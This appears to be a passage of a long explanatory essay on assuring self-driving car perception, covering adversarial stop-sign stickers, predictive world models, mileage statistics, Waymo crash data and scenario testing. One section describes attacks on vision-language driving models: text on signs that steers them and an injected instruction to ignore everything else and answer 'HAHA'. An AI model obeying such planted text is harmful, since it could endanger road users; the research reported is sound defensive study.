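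They call this a systemic fault, meaning a persistent misperception that affects a whole class of scenes. A sensor can have a systemic fault without missing any objects, for example if it places everything ten feet too far to the left or misreads stop signs. A local fault is confined to a few moments or to one sensor, like a radar glitch from a reflection. The architecture is well suited to local faults, because the world rarely changes much in a few frames and other sensors can fill in. Jha and colleagues rely on finding systemic faults before the car goes into service, mainly by testing in simulation.

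Stickers on a sign fall between the two. They affect a single sign, but in every camera frame as the car approaches. If the map includes the sign, the misreading conflicts with the model's prediction. If the sign is new to the car, the model has little to compare with the first misreading and may accept it. The model then predicts a speed limit sign, and the classifier keeps confirming it. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns more generally that errors in a model can accumulate over the sequences of events it predicts.

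Rushby has since become more cautious about what the design can support. The 2020 paper describes prediction error as a single basis for checking the system while it runs, so that "assurance is itself autonomous". By 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby claim only "modest assurance" for a similar design, which they illustrate with white trucks against clouds instead of red cars. They would use it only in front of a conventional backup, which would then be needed less often.

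Certifiers still have good reason to be interested in predictive processing, because it might let developers argue that the world model is accurate enough even though no individual sensor is. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that even the best object detectors rarely exceed 0.9 for precision (the share of reported objects that are real) and recall (the share of real objects reported) on a single image. A safety argument based only on single images would therefore fail.

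### Doubt instead of surprise

Salay and Czarnecki (2022), in *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture*, also propose a fast process and a slow one, but for classifying single objects. They argue that a network trained on images can never be perfectly accurate, because a cyclist is anyone who rides and propels a wheeled vehicle, regardless of appearance. If someone covers a bicycle frame with flowers, the fast classifier may fail. The slow process can use a separate classifier to detect the flowers, then infer that a bicycle covered in flowers is still a bicycle.

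Their slow process runs when the fast one is uncertain and there is time to think. When there isn't time, the fast classifier can report its uncertainty. In their example, a person is walking beside a bicycle and the classifier gives 55% to cyclist, 40% to pedestrian and 5% to car. The smallest set of answers that adds up to 95% is cyclist and pedestrian, so the car should choose an action that is safe for both rather than act on the top answer alone. If the percentages are accurate, that action will be safe at least 95% of the time. By the same reasoning, a car that gives a stop sign a 49% probability should slow down.

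The method needs an action that is safe for every answer in the set, and Salay and Czarnecki acknowledge that there may not be one. It also needs percentages that match the real frequencies, but a successful attack can make a classifier confidently wrong, in which case the slow process may never start. Jha and colleagues' design could still catch the error if something else in the model predicted a different sign. Salay and Czarnecki regard the two proposals as complementary, and a real system would probably need both triggers.

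### What researchers have built and measured

Jha and colleagues called their 2020 paper "purely conceptual" and included no case study. In a later talk under the same title, Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2022) said the design needed experimental validation and that some now existed. Salay and Czarnecki's architecture is also a proposal, though they point to existing methods for some of its components. Researchers have mostly tested separate pieces.

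*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) perhaps comes closest to the full loop. It used a world model's surprise to decide which sensor readings to reject. In tests that included driving in the CARLA simulator, the method kept performance stable under many kinds of noise and sensor failure. This is good evidence that the mechanism works for local faults, but it doesn't show how the method would handle an input designed to avoid surprise.

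Choksi and colleagues added predictive feedback to two existing image classifiers. Each layer of the network learned to reconstruct the activity of the layer below it. For each image, the network then adjusted its layers over several rounds to reduce the reconstruction errors. With the original settings, this helped against several kinds of added noise but did not improve the average score over 19 kinds of image damage. After tuning, that average improved too. Attacks succeeded less often, on average, in later rounds. However, Choksi and colleagues write that their networks "remain far from state-of-the-art adversarial defenses". They also could not find a single group of settings that made another popular type of network robust to every kind of noise.

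The feedback in these networks pulls an unusual image towards what the network has learned images look like. This is a much narrower kind of expectation than a driver's, because it includes no map, memory of the road or traffic law. *Protecting Feed-Forward Networks from Adversarial Attacks Using Predictive Coding* (2024) places such a network in front of an ordinary classifier to undo alterations before the classifier processes the image.

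Generative models, which learn to produce images as well as label them, have a mixed record. Choksi and colleagues cite work by Huang and others in which generative feedback made classifiers more robust on two sets of small images. Another approach compresses each image, reconstructs it, and raises an alarm if the result differs too much from the original. Jha and colleagues consider such checks prudent, but say that changing a few pixels can often defeat them. They cite Carlini and Wagner, who easily bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples.

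Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021) got the most striking result on road signs by using explicit knowledge. Their system, described in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, combines a sign classifier with simpler detectors for features such as shape and content, and with rules such as "a stop sign is an octagon". Training gives each rule a weight, and the system outputs the answer with the most support overall. On stop signs under the attack from Eykholt's team, the classifier alone was right 5% of the time and the combined system 87.5%, with no loss of accuracy on clean signs. The percentages come in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests a test of only about 40 images.

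The stickers in that test targeted the main classifier rather than the whole system. They left the sign's outline alone, so the octagon rule was easy to apply. Gürel and colleagues also tried attacks designed on a learned copy of the whole system, which is a harder test but still gives the attacker less than full access. A classifier trained to withstand patches over parts of the image also did well without any rules, scoring 90% on stickered signs, though it lost 5 points on clean ones. Adding the rules raised both scores to 100%.

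### Driving models that can read

Nobody can write rules for every situation, so some researchers hope to get the knowledge from vision-language models, which are trained on images and text together and can answer questions about a scene. The training data probably included advertisements on vans and traffic rules about bicycles, so nobody has to program either. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that these models show promise in unexpected driving situations, but that printed adversarial patches remain a major concern.

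Language can help even without a language model in the car. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, had a vision-language model describe each type of sign in a sentence, and trained ordinary sign classifiers to match their image features to the descriptions. Accuracy under shadow attacks rose by up to 12.5 percentage points. Against stickers made with Eykholt's method, the gain on German signs was only about 2 to 5 points, and one network's accuracy rose from 50.4% to 54.8%. The attacks were designed against other, fixed networks, so an attacker who targeted the new ones might do better. MohajerAnsari and colleagues discard the language component after training, so the finished classifier cannot reason about a strange sign.

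A model that keeps its language ability in the car can be misled by ordinary writing. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, searched automatically for wordings that would steer such models when they appeared on signs in view of the camera. The signs misled models for driving, drone landing and aerial tracking, as well as a real robotic vehicle, more consistently than earlier attacks did. Text can also reach a model by other routes. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) simulated a compromised app or navigation service by inserting a short sentence into the model's written instructions. The sentence, which told the model to ignore everything else and answer "HAHA", overrode the camera images.

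Drivers have to obey some text, so distrusting all of it would not solve this. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) tested a driving model on edited photographs of real streets. In one, the model mistook an advertisement for an instruction and output a right turn. In another, it was instructed to drive forward and did so despite a "Road Closed" sign. Giving less weight to text would help prevent the first error but make the second more likely. The paper proposes checking text against the rest of the scene. In a simulated drone landing, this check led the model to reject a written instruction that pointed to a roof with people on it.

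A vision-language model could serve as the slower level in Jha and colleagues' design, where it would probably recognise the painted bicycle as a painting. But that level can overrule the sensors. If somebody paints a convincing instruction on the van instead of a bicycle, the model may cause an error rather than correct one.

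## Could enough test miles settle the question?

A certifier who cannot follow how a network reaches its outputs could count accidents instead. If a car has driven far enough without killing anyone, it may not matter how it tells a painted bicycle from a real one. The distance required depends on how safe the car has to be.

### The targets

The settled target for airliners is that a catastrophic failure, meaning one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, must be so unlikely that none is expected in the operational life of all aircraft of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, which gives a limit of roughly one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

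Cars have no agreed safety target. American drivers have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles, so a car ten times safer would have about one. At an average of 25 mph, that is one per 40 million hours. (Bloomfield and Rushby print the rate as 4 × 10^-7 per hour, which looks like a slip for 2.5 × 10^-8.) Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the public would accept even this rate. They quote Herbert Diess, then head of Volkswagen, as saying that 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, although human drivers there kill ten times as many. They describe a target of 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers as widely accepted. The 1,000-fold target allows one fatal accident per 4 billion hours, which is stricter than the airliner standard.

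Waymo, the leading American operator of driverless taxis, cites a model by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. In that model, releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

### What driving without a failure shows

Suppose a system fails at random at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). Nobody knows λ, so suppose the tester starts with a uniform prior, which treats every possible value as equally likely.

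Suppose a system has a constant failure rate λ, and all values of λ are treated as equally likely before testing. After n hours without a failure, the probability of surviving m more is n/(n+m). This is the integral of e^(−λ(n+m)) over all values of λ, which is 1/(n+m), divided by the integral of e^(−λn), which is 1/n. When m equals n, the probability is one half, so based on the test alone, a system that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of failing in the next year.

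The uniform prior is pessimistic because it gives a lot of weight to high failure rates. A common alternative, which weights each rate by 1/√λ, gives a probability of √(n/(n+m)), or 71% when m equals n. With either prior, a tester still needs something like a billion hours of testing to have reasonable confidence in a billion hours without a failure. That would take about 114,000 years with one copy running day and night, or 114 years with 1,000 copies.

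Matching human drivers is a much easier target. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND asked how many miles a driverless car would need to cover to show that it is as safe as a human driver. In the United States, about 1.09 people die per 100 million miles driven. If the car had the same death rate, the probability of driving n miles without a death would be e^(−1.09n/100,000,000). To claim with 95% confidence that the car is no worse, the tester needs this probability to be at most 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 5%, the car must drive about 3/1.09 times 100 million miles, or 275 million miles, without a death.

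A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Showing that the car is ten times safer than people takes 2.75 billion miles without a death. These figures assume that the test roads resemble the roads the car will use later, and that the car stays the same.

### Every update puts the old miles in question

The car's makers keep changing its software. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, test miles support a reliability claim only for the software version used to drive them, and every new version needs some road testing.

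Engineers who change a conventional program can often show which functions the change does not affect. Retraining a network can shift all its weights at once, so a car that has become better at recognising unusual lorries may have become slightly worse at recognising cyclists. Miles driven with the old version are still some evidence, since the new version usually has much in common with it, but nobody knows how to calculate how much weight to give them. Freezing the software would solve this statistical problem, but even a fleet covering 4 million miles a week would need about 16 months to reach 275 million, and its makers would have to leave every fault they found unrepaired until then.

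Another idea is to predict reliability from the trend across software versions. Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's public road testing, using the rate at which human test drivers took over from the software. They concluded that such models could help a company plan its tests if it checked and recalibrated the predictions. Their later work, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), rejects extrapolating the trend as a basis for safety claims. Takeovers are not accidents, and a version that needs fewer of them than the last can still contain a new, dangerous fault.

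### Starting with some confidence

Aircraft have an excellent safety record, although their makers do not test them for 114,000 years. Before testing begins, the makers already have good reasons to believe that the system contains no dangerous faults, because engineers have checked its specification, software and backup components. Conservative Bayesian inference can combine that belief with the test results without giving the belief too much weight.

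Let p be the tester's confidence, before any testing, that the system has no fault and so will never fail. With probability 1 − p it has a fault and fails at some unknown rate λ. After n hours without a failure, the probability of surviving m more is

(p + (1 − p)e^(−λ(n+m))) / (p + (1 − p)e^(−λn)).

The conservative choice is the λ that makes this number smallest. A very high rate would barely lower the number, because the test would almost certainly have exposed the failures. A very low rate would also have little effect, because the system would probably survive the next m hours anyway. The worst rate lies in between. For p = 0.95 and m = 10n, it is about one failure per 4n hours, which gives a survival probability of about 96%. Under the uniform prior, the same test would give n/(n + 10n), or about 9%.

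Most of that 96% comes from p, however. With no testing, the bound would be 95%, since the system has at least that chance of being free of faults. If p is only 0.5, the same test gives a bound of about 60%, and if p is 0.1, about 16%. The method is very useful when a tester has well-founded confidence that the system is free of faults, but n hours of driving do little to make up for a lack of that confidence.

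Bloomfield and Rushby say that systems built with machine learning may be ineligible for the method, because it relies on traditional assurance to justify a high p, the probability that the system is free of faults. That seems too mild. Object detectors routinely miss things, so the probability that a detector is free of faults is practically zero. The claim would have to be that those misses never cause the whole car to have an accident, and nothing yet justifies 95% confidence in that either.

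A tester can make a weaker claim, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some small number. *Safety Case Templates* describes this version and suggests that fairly high prior confidence could reduce the required mileage to a feasible level. Someone must still justify the 90% figure. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* warns that naive attempts to be conservative can make the result too optimistic.

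### Building confidence in stages

Confidence for a billion hours of flight can be built up in stages. When an aircraft type enters service, only a few copies are flying, and together they may log 100,000 hours in the first year. With p = 0.95, 10,000 hours of testing are enough for that year under the tenfold rule. If the year passes without a failure, its 100,000 hours support the next million, and so on as the fleet grows. Bloomfield and Rushby call this bootstrapping. Five such steps lead from 10,000 hours to a billion, and the total risk across all five stays below 5%, because the system has a 95% chance of containing no fault.

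Driverless taxi companies also start with a few cars in one city and expand. This is sensible because it limits how many people an unknown fault can hurt. But without the high p, each tenfold expansion is risky. On the uniform prior, a fleet with a perfect record has only a 9% chance of keeping it through a stage ten times as long. A new city may also contain things that the old one did not, which would make the earlier miles weaker evidence of safety there.

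### What 271 million driverless miles show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock's method requires. Waymo used several versions of the software over those miles, so they do not settle the question in the way the method was meant to, but they are far more evidence than anyone had a few years ago.

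Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77, a reduction of 82%. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle also fell by 82%, and crashes with a serious injury or a death by 95%. The reduction in injury crashes varies a lot by type:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
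|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end collisions account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and insurance industry researchers found that Waymo's cars are seldom the striking vehicle. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 American crashes involving highly automated vehicles. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 22% of these crashes to the police, so raw crash counts can be very misleading.

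In about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, while human drivers had 4.06 per million. The ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate is 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with nonfatal injuries, it is 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). The check isn't fully independent, because Teoh and colleagues had to use Waymo's own mileage. No federal rule makes companies publish their mileage, and Waymo's competitors release little or nothing.

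The intervals are much wider for individual types of crash. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but that estimate rests on two crashes, and the interval for the ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate runs from 0.02 to 0.37. For cyclist crashes the ratio was 1.19, slightly worse than human drivers, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's later figures show nine cyclist crashes where the benchmark predicts 65, which makes a real reduction much more likely, but it took five times the mileage to show this even for a category as broad as cyclists.

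#### Which humans?

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues find 1.27. Waymo weights its figure towards the busier streets where its cars mostly drive, and includes the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area and exclude unreported crashes for both human drivers and Waymo's cars. Waymo calculates a 90% reduction for the city, while Teoh and colleagues' rates imply a reduction of about 76%. Dropping only the correction for unreported crashes would lower Waymo's overall figure from 82% to about 74%.

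Some critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that Waymo is compared with a human fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. But in a 25-million-mile study that Waymo cites, bodily injury insurance claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven vehicles and 90% lower than for recent models, so newer cars explain little of the gap. Drunk, tired and distracted drivers may explain more of it, but nobody records how many miles they drive, so it is hard to build a benchmark of sober and attentive drivers.

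Empty cars also reduce the number of injury crashes. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes Teoh and colleagues studied had nobody inside to be injured. But this can't be the main explanation for the drop in injury crashes, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as injury crashes did.

Pooling data from different versions of the software looks less worrying than it might. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an early comparison at 7.1 million miles, which found 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. The figure at 271 million miles is nearly the same, so years of updates have not made the average much worse.

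#### Deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately, on the grounds that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Its published figures still allow a rough estimate. The 95% reduction in crashes with a serious injury or worse corresponds to three crashes where the benchmark predicts 58, so at most three of the crashes it has confirmed in that category were fatal. (It leaves out cases for which it has not yet obtained the police report.)

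Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles they studied. Human drivers in the same places were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 1.1 per 50 million. At that rate, human drivers would cover 50 million miles without a fatal crash about a third of the time. Over 271 million miles, they would have about six. Zero fatal crashes over that distance would be strong evidence that the cars kill less often than people do. Three would be weaker evidence, because human drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time. A large reduction in deaths is plausible, given how much serious injuries have fallen, but the public data are not yet enough to establish it.

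### Thirteen cars in construction zones

On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a motorway construction zone. Five more did so on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off lanes, according to The Washington Times (2026). A passenger in one incident that May told reporters the car sped up as it approached the lights and construction signs.

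Waymo stopped its cars from using motorways and then recalled nearly 3,900 of them after some had entered construction zones. According to the recall notice, quoted in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, the software gave too much weight to avoiding other dangers on the motorway, did not recognise the construction zone, or both. So perception may have failed in some cases and the choice of action in others. The cars began receiving new software on 16 June and started returning to motorways on 25 June, according to NHTSA (2026), the American road safety regulator. Under the strict rule about versions, the count of test miles restarted with that update.

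The failures came five on one day and seven on another because the cars shared software, met the same kind of scene and made the same mistake. Random, independent failures would not cluster this way. The formulas above assume a constant failure rate, which describes systemic faults like this one badly. The risk depends on how often the car meets such a scene and what it does there.

Waymo's cars have also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, as Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*. American drivers must generally stop when a school bus extends its stop sign and flashes its red lights, because children may be about to cross. If a car drives past when no child is in the road, there is no crash, so crash reports miss the failure.

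Neither problem was likely to show up in the crash comparison, which covers only surface streets, not motorways, and counts collisions rather than mistakes. Even a fault that causes injuries can barely change the average. Suppose a car encounters a certain scene once every million miles and always misreads it, and one in a hundred of those misreadings injures someone. Over 271 million miles, there would be 271 misreadings and about three injury crashes, out of a total of roughly 180. The overall reduction would still round to 82%.

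For a fault like this, it is more useful to count encounters than miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car's chance of failing to stop for a school bus is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 encounters without a failure, by the same arithmetic that gave 275 million miles. The encounters would have to differ in light, traffic and road layout, because passing one parked bus 3,000 times is closer to a single test. A fleet might need years to meet that many buses by chance, but a tester who already suspects a problem with school buses can stage or simulate the encounters.

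## What can behavioural tests find?

Staging encounters with school buses changes the tester's aim from estimating a car's accident rate per billion miles to finding whole classes of scene that the car misreads and checking that it still behaves safely in them. The tester can do this without understanding the network. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) describes the same change in European vehicle approval, where scenario tests assess the behaviour of the whole system rather than the mechanisms of its components.

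### Scenarios and their combinations

A scenario describes the road, the conditions and what the other road users do during a short piece of driving. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) lists four levels of detail. For the stop sign, a functional scenario is a plain sentence, such as "a car approaches a stickered stop sign at dusk". An abstract scenario puts this into a form a computer can process. A logical scenario adds ranges, perhaps a speed of 20 to 40 mph and stickers over 5% to 20% of the sign. A concrete scenario fixes every value, say 31 mph and 12%, so a tester can run it.

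Testers draw the scenarios from the operational design domain. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) adopts a widely used model that divides the domain into six layers. At a junction with a stop sign, these would be the shape of the road, the sign, any roadworks, the lorry that blocks the view, the weather and light, and digital information such as the car's map.

Each layer can vary, and the combinations soon become unmanageable. Ten conditions with four possible values each give 4^10, or about a million, scenarios. At a minute each, they would take two years to run one after another. A common compromise is to cover every pair of values, which takes only a few dozen well-chosen tests. These tests can miss a failure that occurs only when dusk, rain, partial cover and stickers coincide, because those four conditions have 256 combinations and 30 tests can include at most 30 of them.

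*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) proposes a way to measure what a set of tests has covered. Engineers reduce the number of parameters, rule out impossible combinations, divide each parameter into bins and count how many combinations of bins the completed tests fall into. How complete the coverage has to be remains undecided. For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine testing experts from nine companies, and none reported an established method for deciding when coverage is sufficient.

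Even tests that covered every bin would reveal little about whether stickers can fool the system. One of Eykholt's sticker designs fooled the classifier more often than the other, but both might fall into the same bin, so passing a test with one would count as covering the other.

### Changes that should make no difference

Testers normally need to know the right answer for each test. Metamorphic testing reduces this need by comparing two runs. For example, a car approaches a plain stop sign, then the same sign with stickers. The tester doesn't have to specify where the car should stop, only that the stickers should make no difference. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) reports that Lindvall and others used the method on simulated drones and found collisions and perception failures.

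Some changes to a scene should alter the car's behaviour in a known direction. For example, rain should not make the car approach the junction faster. *AutoMT* (2025) uses language models to derive such rules from traffic law. Its changes include extra pedestrians, new signs, snow and darkness.

A car that ignores all stop signs passes the sticker test because it behaves the same with or without stickers, so the tester also needs to check that the car stops at a plain sign. Someone must also decide which changes are irrelevant. A sticker in the corner of the sign is clearly irrelevant, but a bag over the whole sign is not, even though a driver who knows the junction would stop anyway.

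### Putting the misreading in by hand

Fault injection tests how the rest of the car responds when perception is wrong. Instead of trying to fool the network, the tester uses a program to intercept its output and replace, for example, "stop sign" with "speed limit 45". The error can last for one frame, half a second or the whole approach to the sign. If the car still stops after half a second of wrong labels but not after two seconds, the longest misreading it can tolerate is somewhere between the two.

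The sticker experiments lacked this link between network and vehicle. The same method can add a sign that isn't there, which would be a useful test for cars that keep a sign in memory until they have passed it. Jha and colleagues also propose fault injection for their predictive design, to test whether the system registers surprise whenever it should.

Injecting faults shows what an error would do, but not how often it will happen. The injected faults also have to resemble real errors. A tracker can easily filter out misreadings scattered at random over the frames, but stickers can cause misreadings in many consecutive frames.

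### Automated search

A computer can also search for dangerous scenarios automatically. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) used an evolutionary search to do this. In one scenario, a pedestrian crosses in front of the car, and the program varies the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian sets off. It runs 20 versions and scores each by how close it came to a failure. It then creates new versions by mixing and slightly altering the numbers from earlier ones, favouring the most dangerous, and runs those too. For a stop sign, the program could vary the stickers and the angle of the sun, and score each run by how far the car overshot the line.

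Sorokin and colleagues tested two driving systems in three scenarios, with searches lasting 2.5 to 6 hours. A search that used only a detailed simulator found 74 failures per run on average. Their method, which also uses a faster, cruder simulator whenever it is predicted to give the same result as the detailed one, found 156. Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, searched around near misses and exposed 128.7% more failures than random testing.

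These totals count failed simulations, not separate defects. In the pedestrian scenario, Sorokin and colleagues' method found 247 failures per run by varying three numbers, so many are probably near copies. The experiments also confirmed failures only in the detailed simulator, and nobody repeated them on a road. Neither system read signs. One detected obstacles with lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and the other was a motion planner. The experiments are good evidence that search finds simulated failures faster than chance does, but they don't show how many would happen to a real car.

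### Comparing the true scene with the world model

Jha and colleagues propose a test for systemic faults, the persistent misperceptions that their prediction-error check cannot catch. The test uses a simulator, which contains an exact description of its scene. The simulator turns this description into sensor data, and the car's perception software builds its world model from the data. A program then compares the model with the description. If the software cannot detect red cars, they will be in the description but missing from the model.

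Jha and colleagues suggest that a few million simulated miles through representative scenarios, with some rain and fog added, could give reasonable assurance that systemic faults are absent. That is far less than the 275 million miles needed to compare death rates with those of human drivers.

A systemic fault affects a substantial part of the scenes a car may meet, so it should show up early. If a type of scene occurs once per million miles, a car has a 95% chance of meeting it within 3 million miles, and most red cars appear much sooner. People who collect test miles are usually also looking for very rare cases, which this test does not cover.

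The comparison also detects misreadings that do no harm, so it could reveal a fault the first time it occurs, even if that fault would barely show up in crash statistics.

Developers can also repeat the test after every software update. At 25 mph, 3 million miles take 120,000 hours, or five days on 1,000 computers simulating the driving in real time.

The test depends on several assumptions. The simulated world has to contain whatever triggers the fault. If all its stop signs are clean, for example, the sticker problem will never appear. Someone also has to define which differences matter, because an extra "ghost" vehicle in the model may be harmless, while a real vehicle placed ten feet to the left of its true position may not be. The most doubtful assumption is that the network misreads simulated images in the same situations as real ones.

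### Do networks see simulated roads as they see real ones?

*Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) measured this directly by rebuilding recorded drives from South Korea in a digital twin, a simulated copy of a real place, and running three detectors on both versions. On the simulated images, the detectors, which had been trained on real images, kept only 47.5% to 57.6% of their usual score for finding cars, buses and trucks. They kept 58.7% to 69.2% after an image generator made the simulated images look more like photographs. Part of the loss came from vehicles that the reconstruction had slightly misplaced, so the figures do not measure the effect of appearance alone.

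*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes false alarms, caused by a simulator that is harder for the network than reality, from false confidence, caused by one that is easier. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) reports a small experiment that produced both. The team drove a model-sized car around indoor tracks with obstacles and repeated the runs in simulation. One driving system steered directly from camera images, and the other detected obstacles with a depth sensor and then planned a path. The team also tried mixed reality, in which a real car drives on a real track and a computer inserts virtual obstacles into its sensor data.

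| System and track | Failures, real | Failures, simulated | Failures, mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, difficult obstacles | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, difficult obstacles | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

When the researchers gave the second system the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs both on the real track and in simulation. Its failures therefore came from perception, which the simulator had made too easy. There were few runs and the car was a model, but a certifier who relied on these simulations would have been wrong in all three rows. Mixed reality did much better. Testers could use it to put a stickered sign beside a real road, although the sign would still be a computer image.

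Matching outputs on real and synthetic images are not conclusive either. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) examined which parts of an image a network relied on by searching for a small alteration that would shift its output and noting where the alteration fell. They compared 96 real images with synthetic versions from ten image generators, using three networks, for a total of 2,880 comparisons. In 426 of these, the synthetic image ranked well for appearance and matching output, but the network relied on different parts of the picture. For example, a network might get the correct steering angle from the lane markings in one image and from the sky in the other. The 426 cases do not give an error rate, because the rule that identified them ranks cases against one another. Methods of locating the parts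 a network relied on also disagreed for two of the three networks.

One defence is to count only failures that recur in several simulators, as *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) does. This removes many false alarms, but it cannot reveal a failure that no simulator reproduces, and it may discard real failures that appear in only one. In Sorokin and colleagues' data, the crude and detailed simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other, mostly on passes. They agreed on a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios.

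In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) instead let the safety claim weaken when the environment changes. They measure a range of perception error rates in one environment and calculate how safe the system is across that range. They then use data from a new environment to estimate the probability that the error rates there fall inside the range. So far they have tried this only on a synthetic route-following task and a standard toy problem in which a car must climb a hill.

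### Taking simulated results to a track

On a closed track, the light, sensors and car are real, and the tester still controls the scene. Tests there are slow and expensive, so choosing them by simulation helps. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes doing this for a full-size car at a test site in California, using a digital copy of the site. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and went on. The simulation varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they waited.

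The team then repeated selected cases on the track with a dummy. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and one ended in a collision. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track. These percentages would fit counts of 5 out of 8 and 14 out of 15, so they are rough, and they describe a single scenario. Still, the results show that a simulated search can lead testers to a real failure.

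Scenarios that were safe in simulation deserve as much track time as those that were unsafe. If testers repeat only the simulated failures, they will discover false alarms but miss failures that the simulation did not predict. Public roads then add situations nobody thought to test on the track, but testers have less control there. One of Song and colleagues' interviewees described critical failures that occur only occasionally and are very hard to reproduce.

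### Scenes that nobody imagined

A list of scenarios can be complete only with respect to the categories on it. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) criticises coverage measures based on predefined tags because they cannot detect a kind of scene for which nobody made a tag. Simulators have the same limitation. In *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026), a roadside lidar detector was trained on a digital twin and then used on real scenes. In one dataset, two thirds of its confident pedestrian detections were street clutter that the twin did not contain.

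Recorded driving can expose some of the gaps. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) summarises work by De Gelder and others, who measure how much of the operational design domain the recorded scenarios cover and how much of the recorded driving fits the catalogue of scenario categories. Driving that doesn't fit is a candidate for a new category. The amount of recorded driving limits what this method can find. If a category makes up one in 10,000 scenarios, a tester needs about 30,000 recorded scenarios for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

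Testers can also build scenarios from incidents. After Waymo's cars drove into construction zones, a tester could recreate the closed ramp and vary the cones, lights and signs. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) automates this kind of variation for simulated failures, checking that each new scenario runs and that the car fails in it for the same underlying reason. This can stop a known class of failure from recurring, but only after somebody has encountered the first one. Eriksson objects that European regulation in effect makes the public subjects in a continuing experiment. The objection is stronger when a first failure can do more harm, so it applies more to an airliner that may misjudge a runway and kill everyone on board than to a car that may drive between cones and hurt nobody.

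### When developers know the test

If the official test uses Eykholt's stickers, a developer can train the network on those stickers and pass without making it better at reading other damaged signs. *Fail2Drive* (2026) offers a way to detect this in simulation. It pairs each familiar route with a version that has one change, keeping the place and the traffic identical. If a system handles the familiar route but fails on the changed version, it may have learned the route rather than how to drive.

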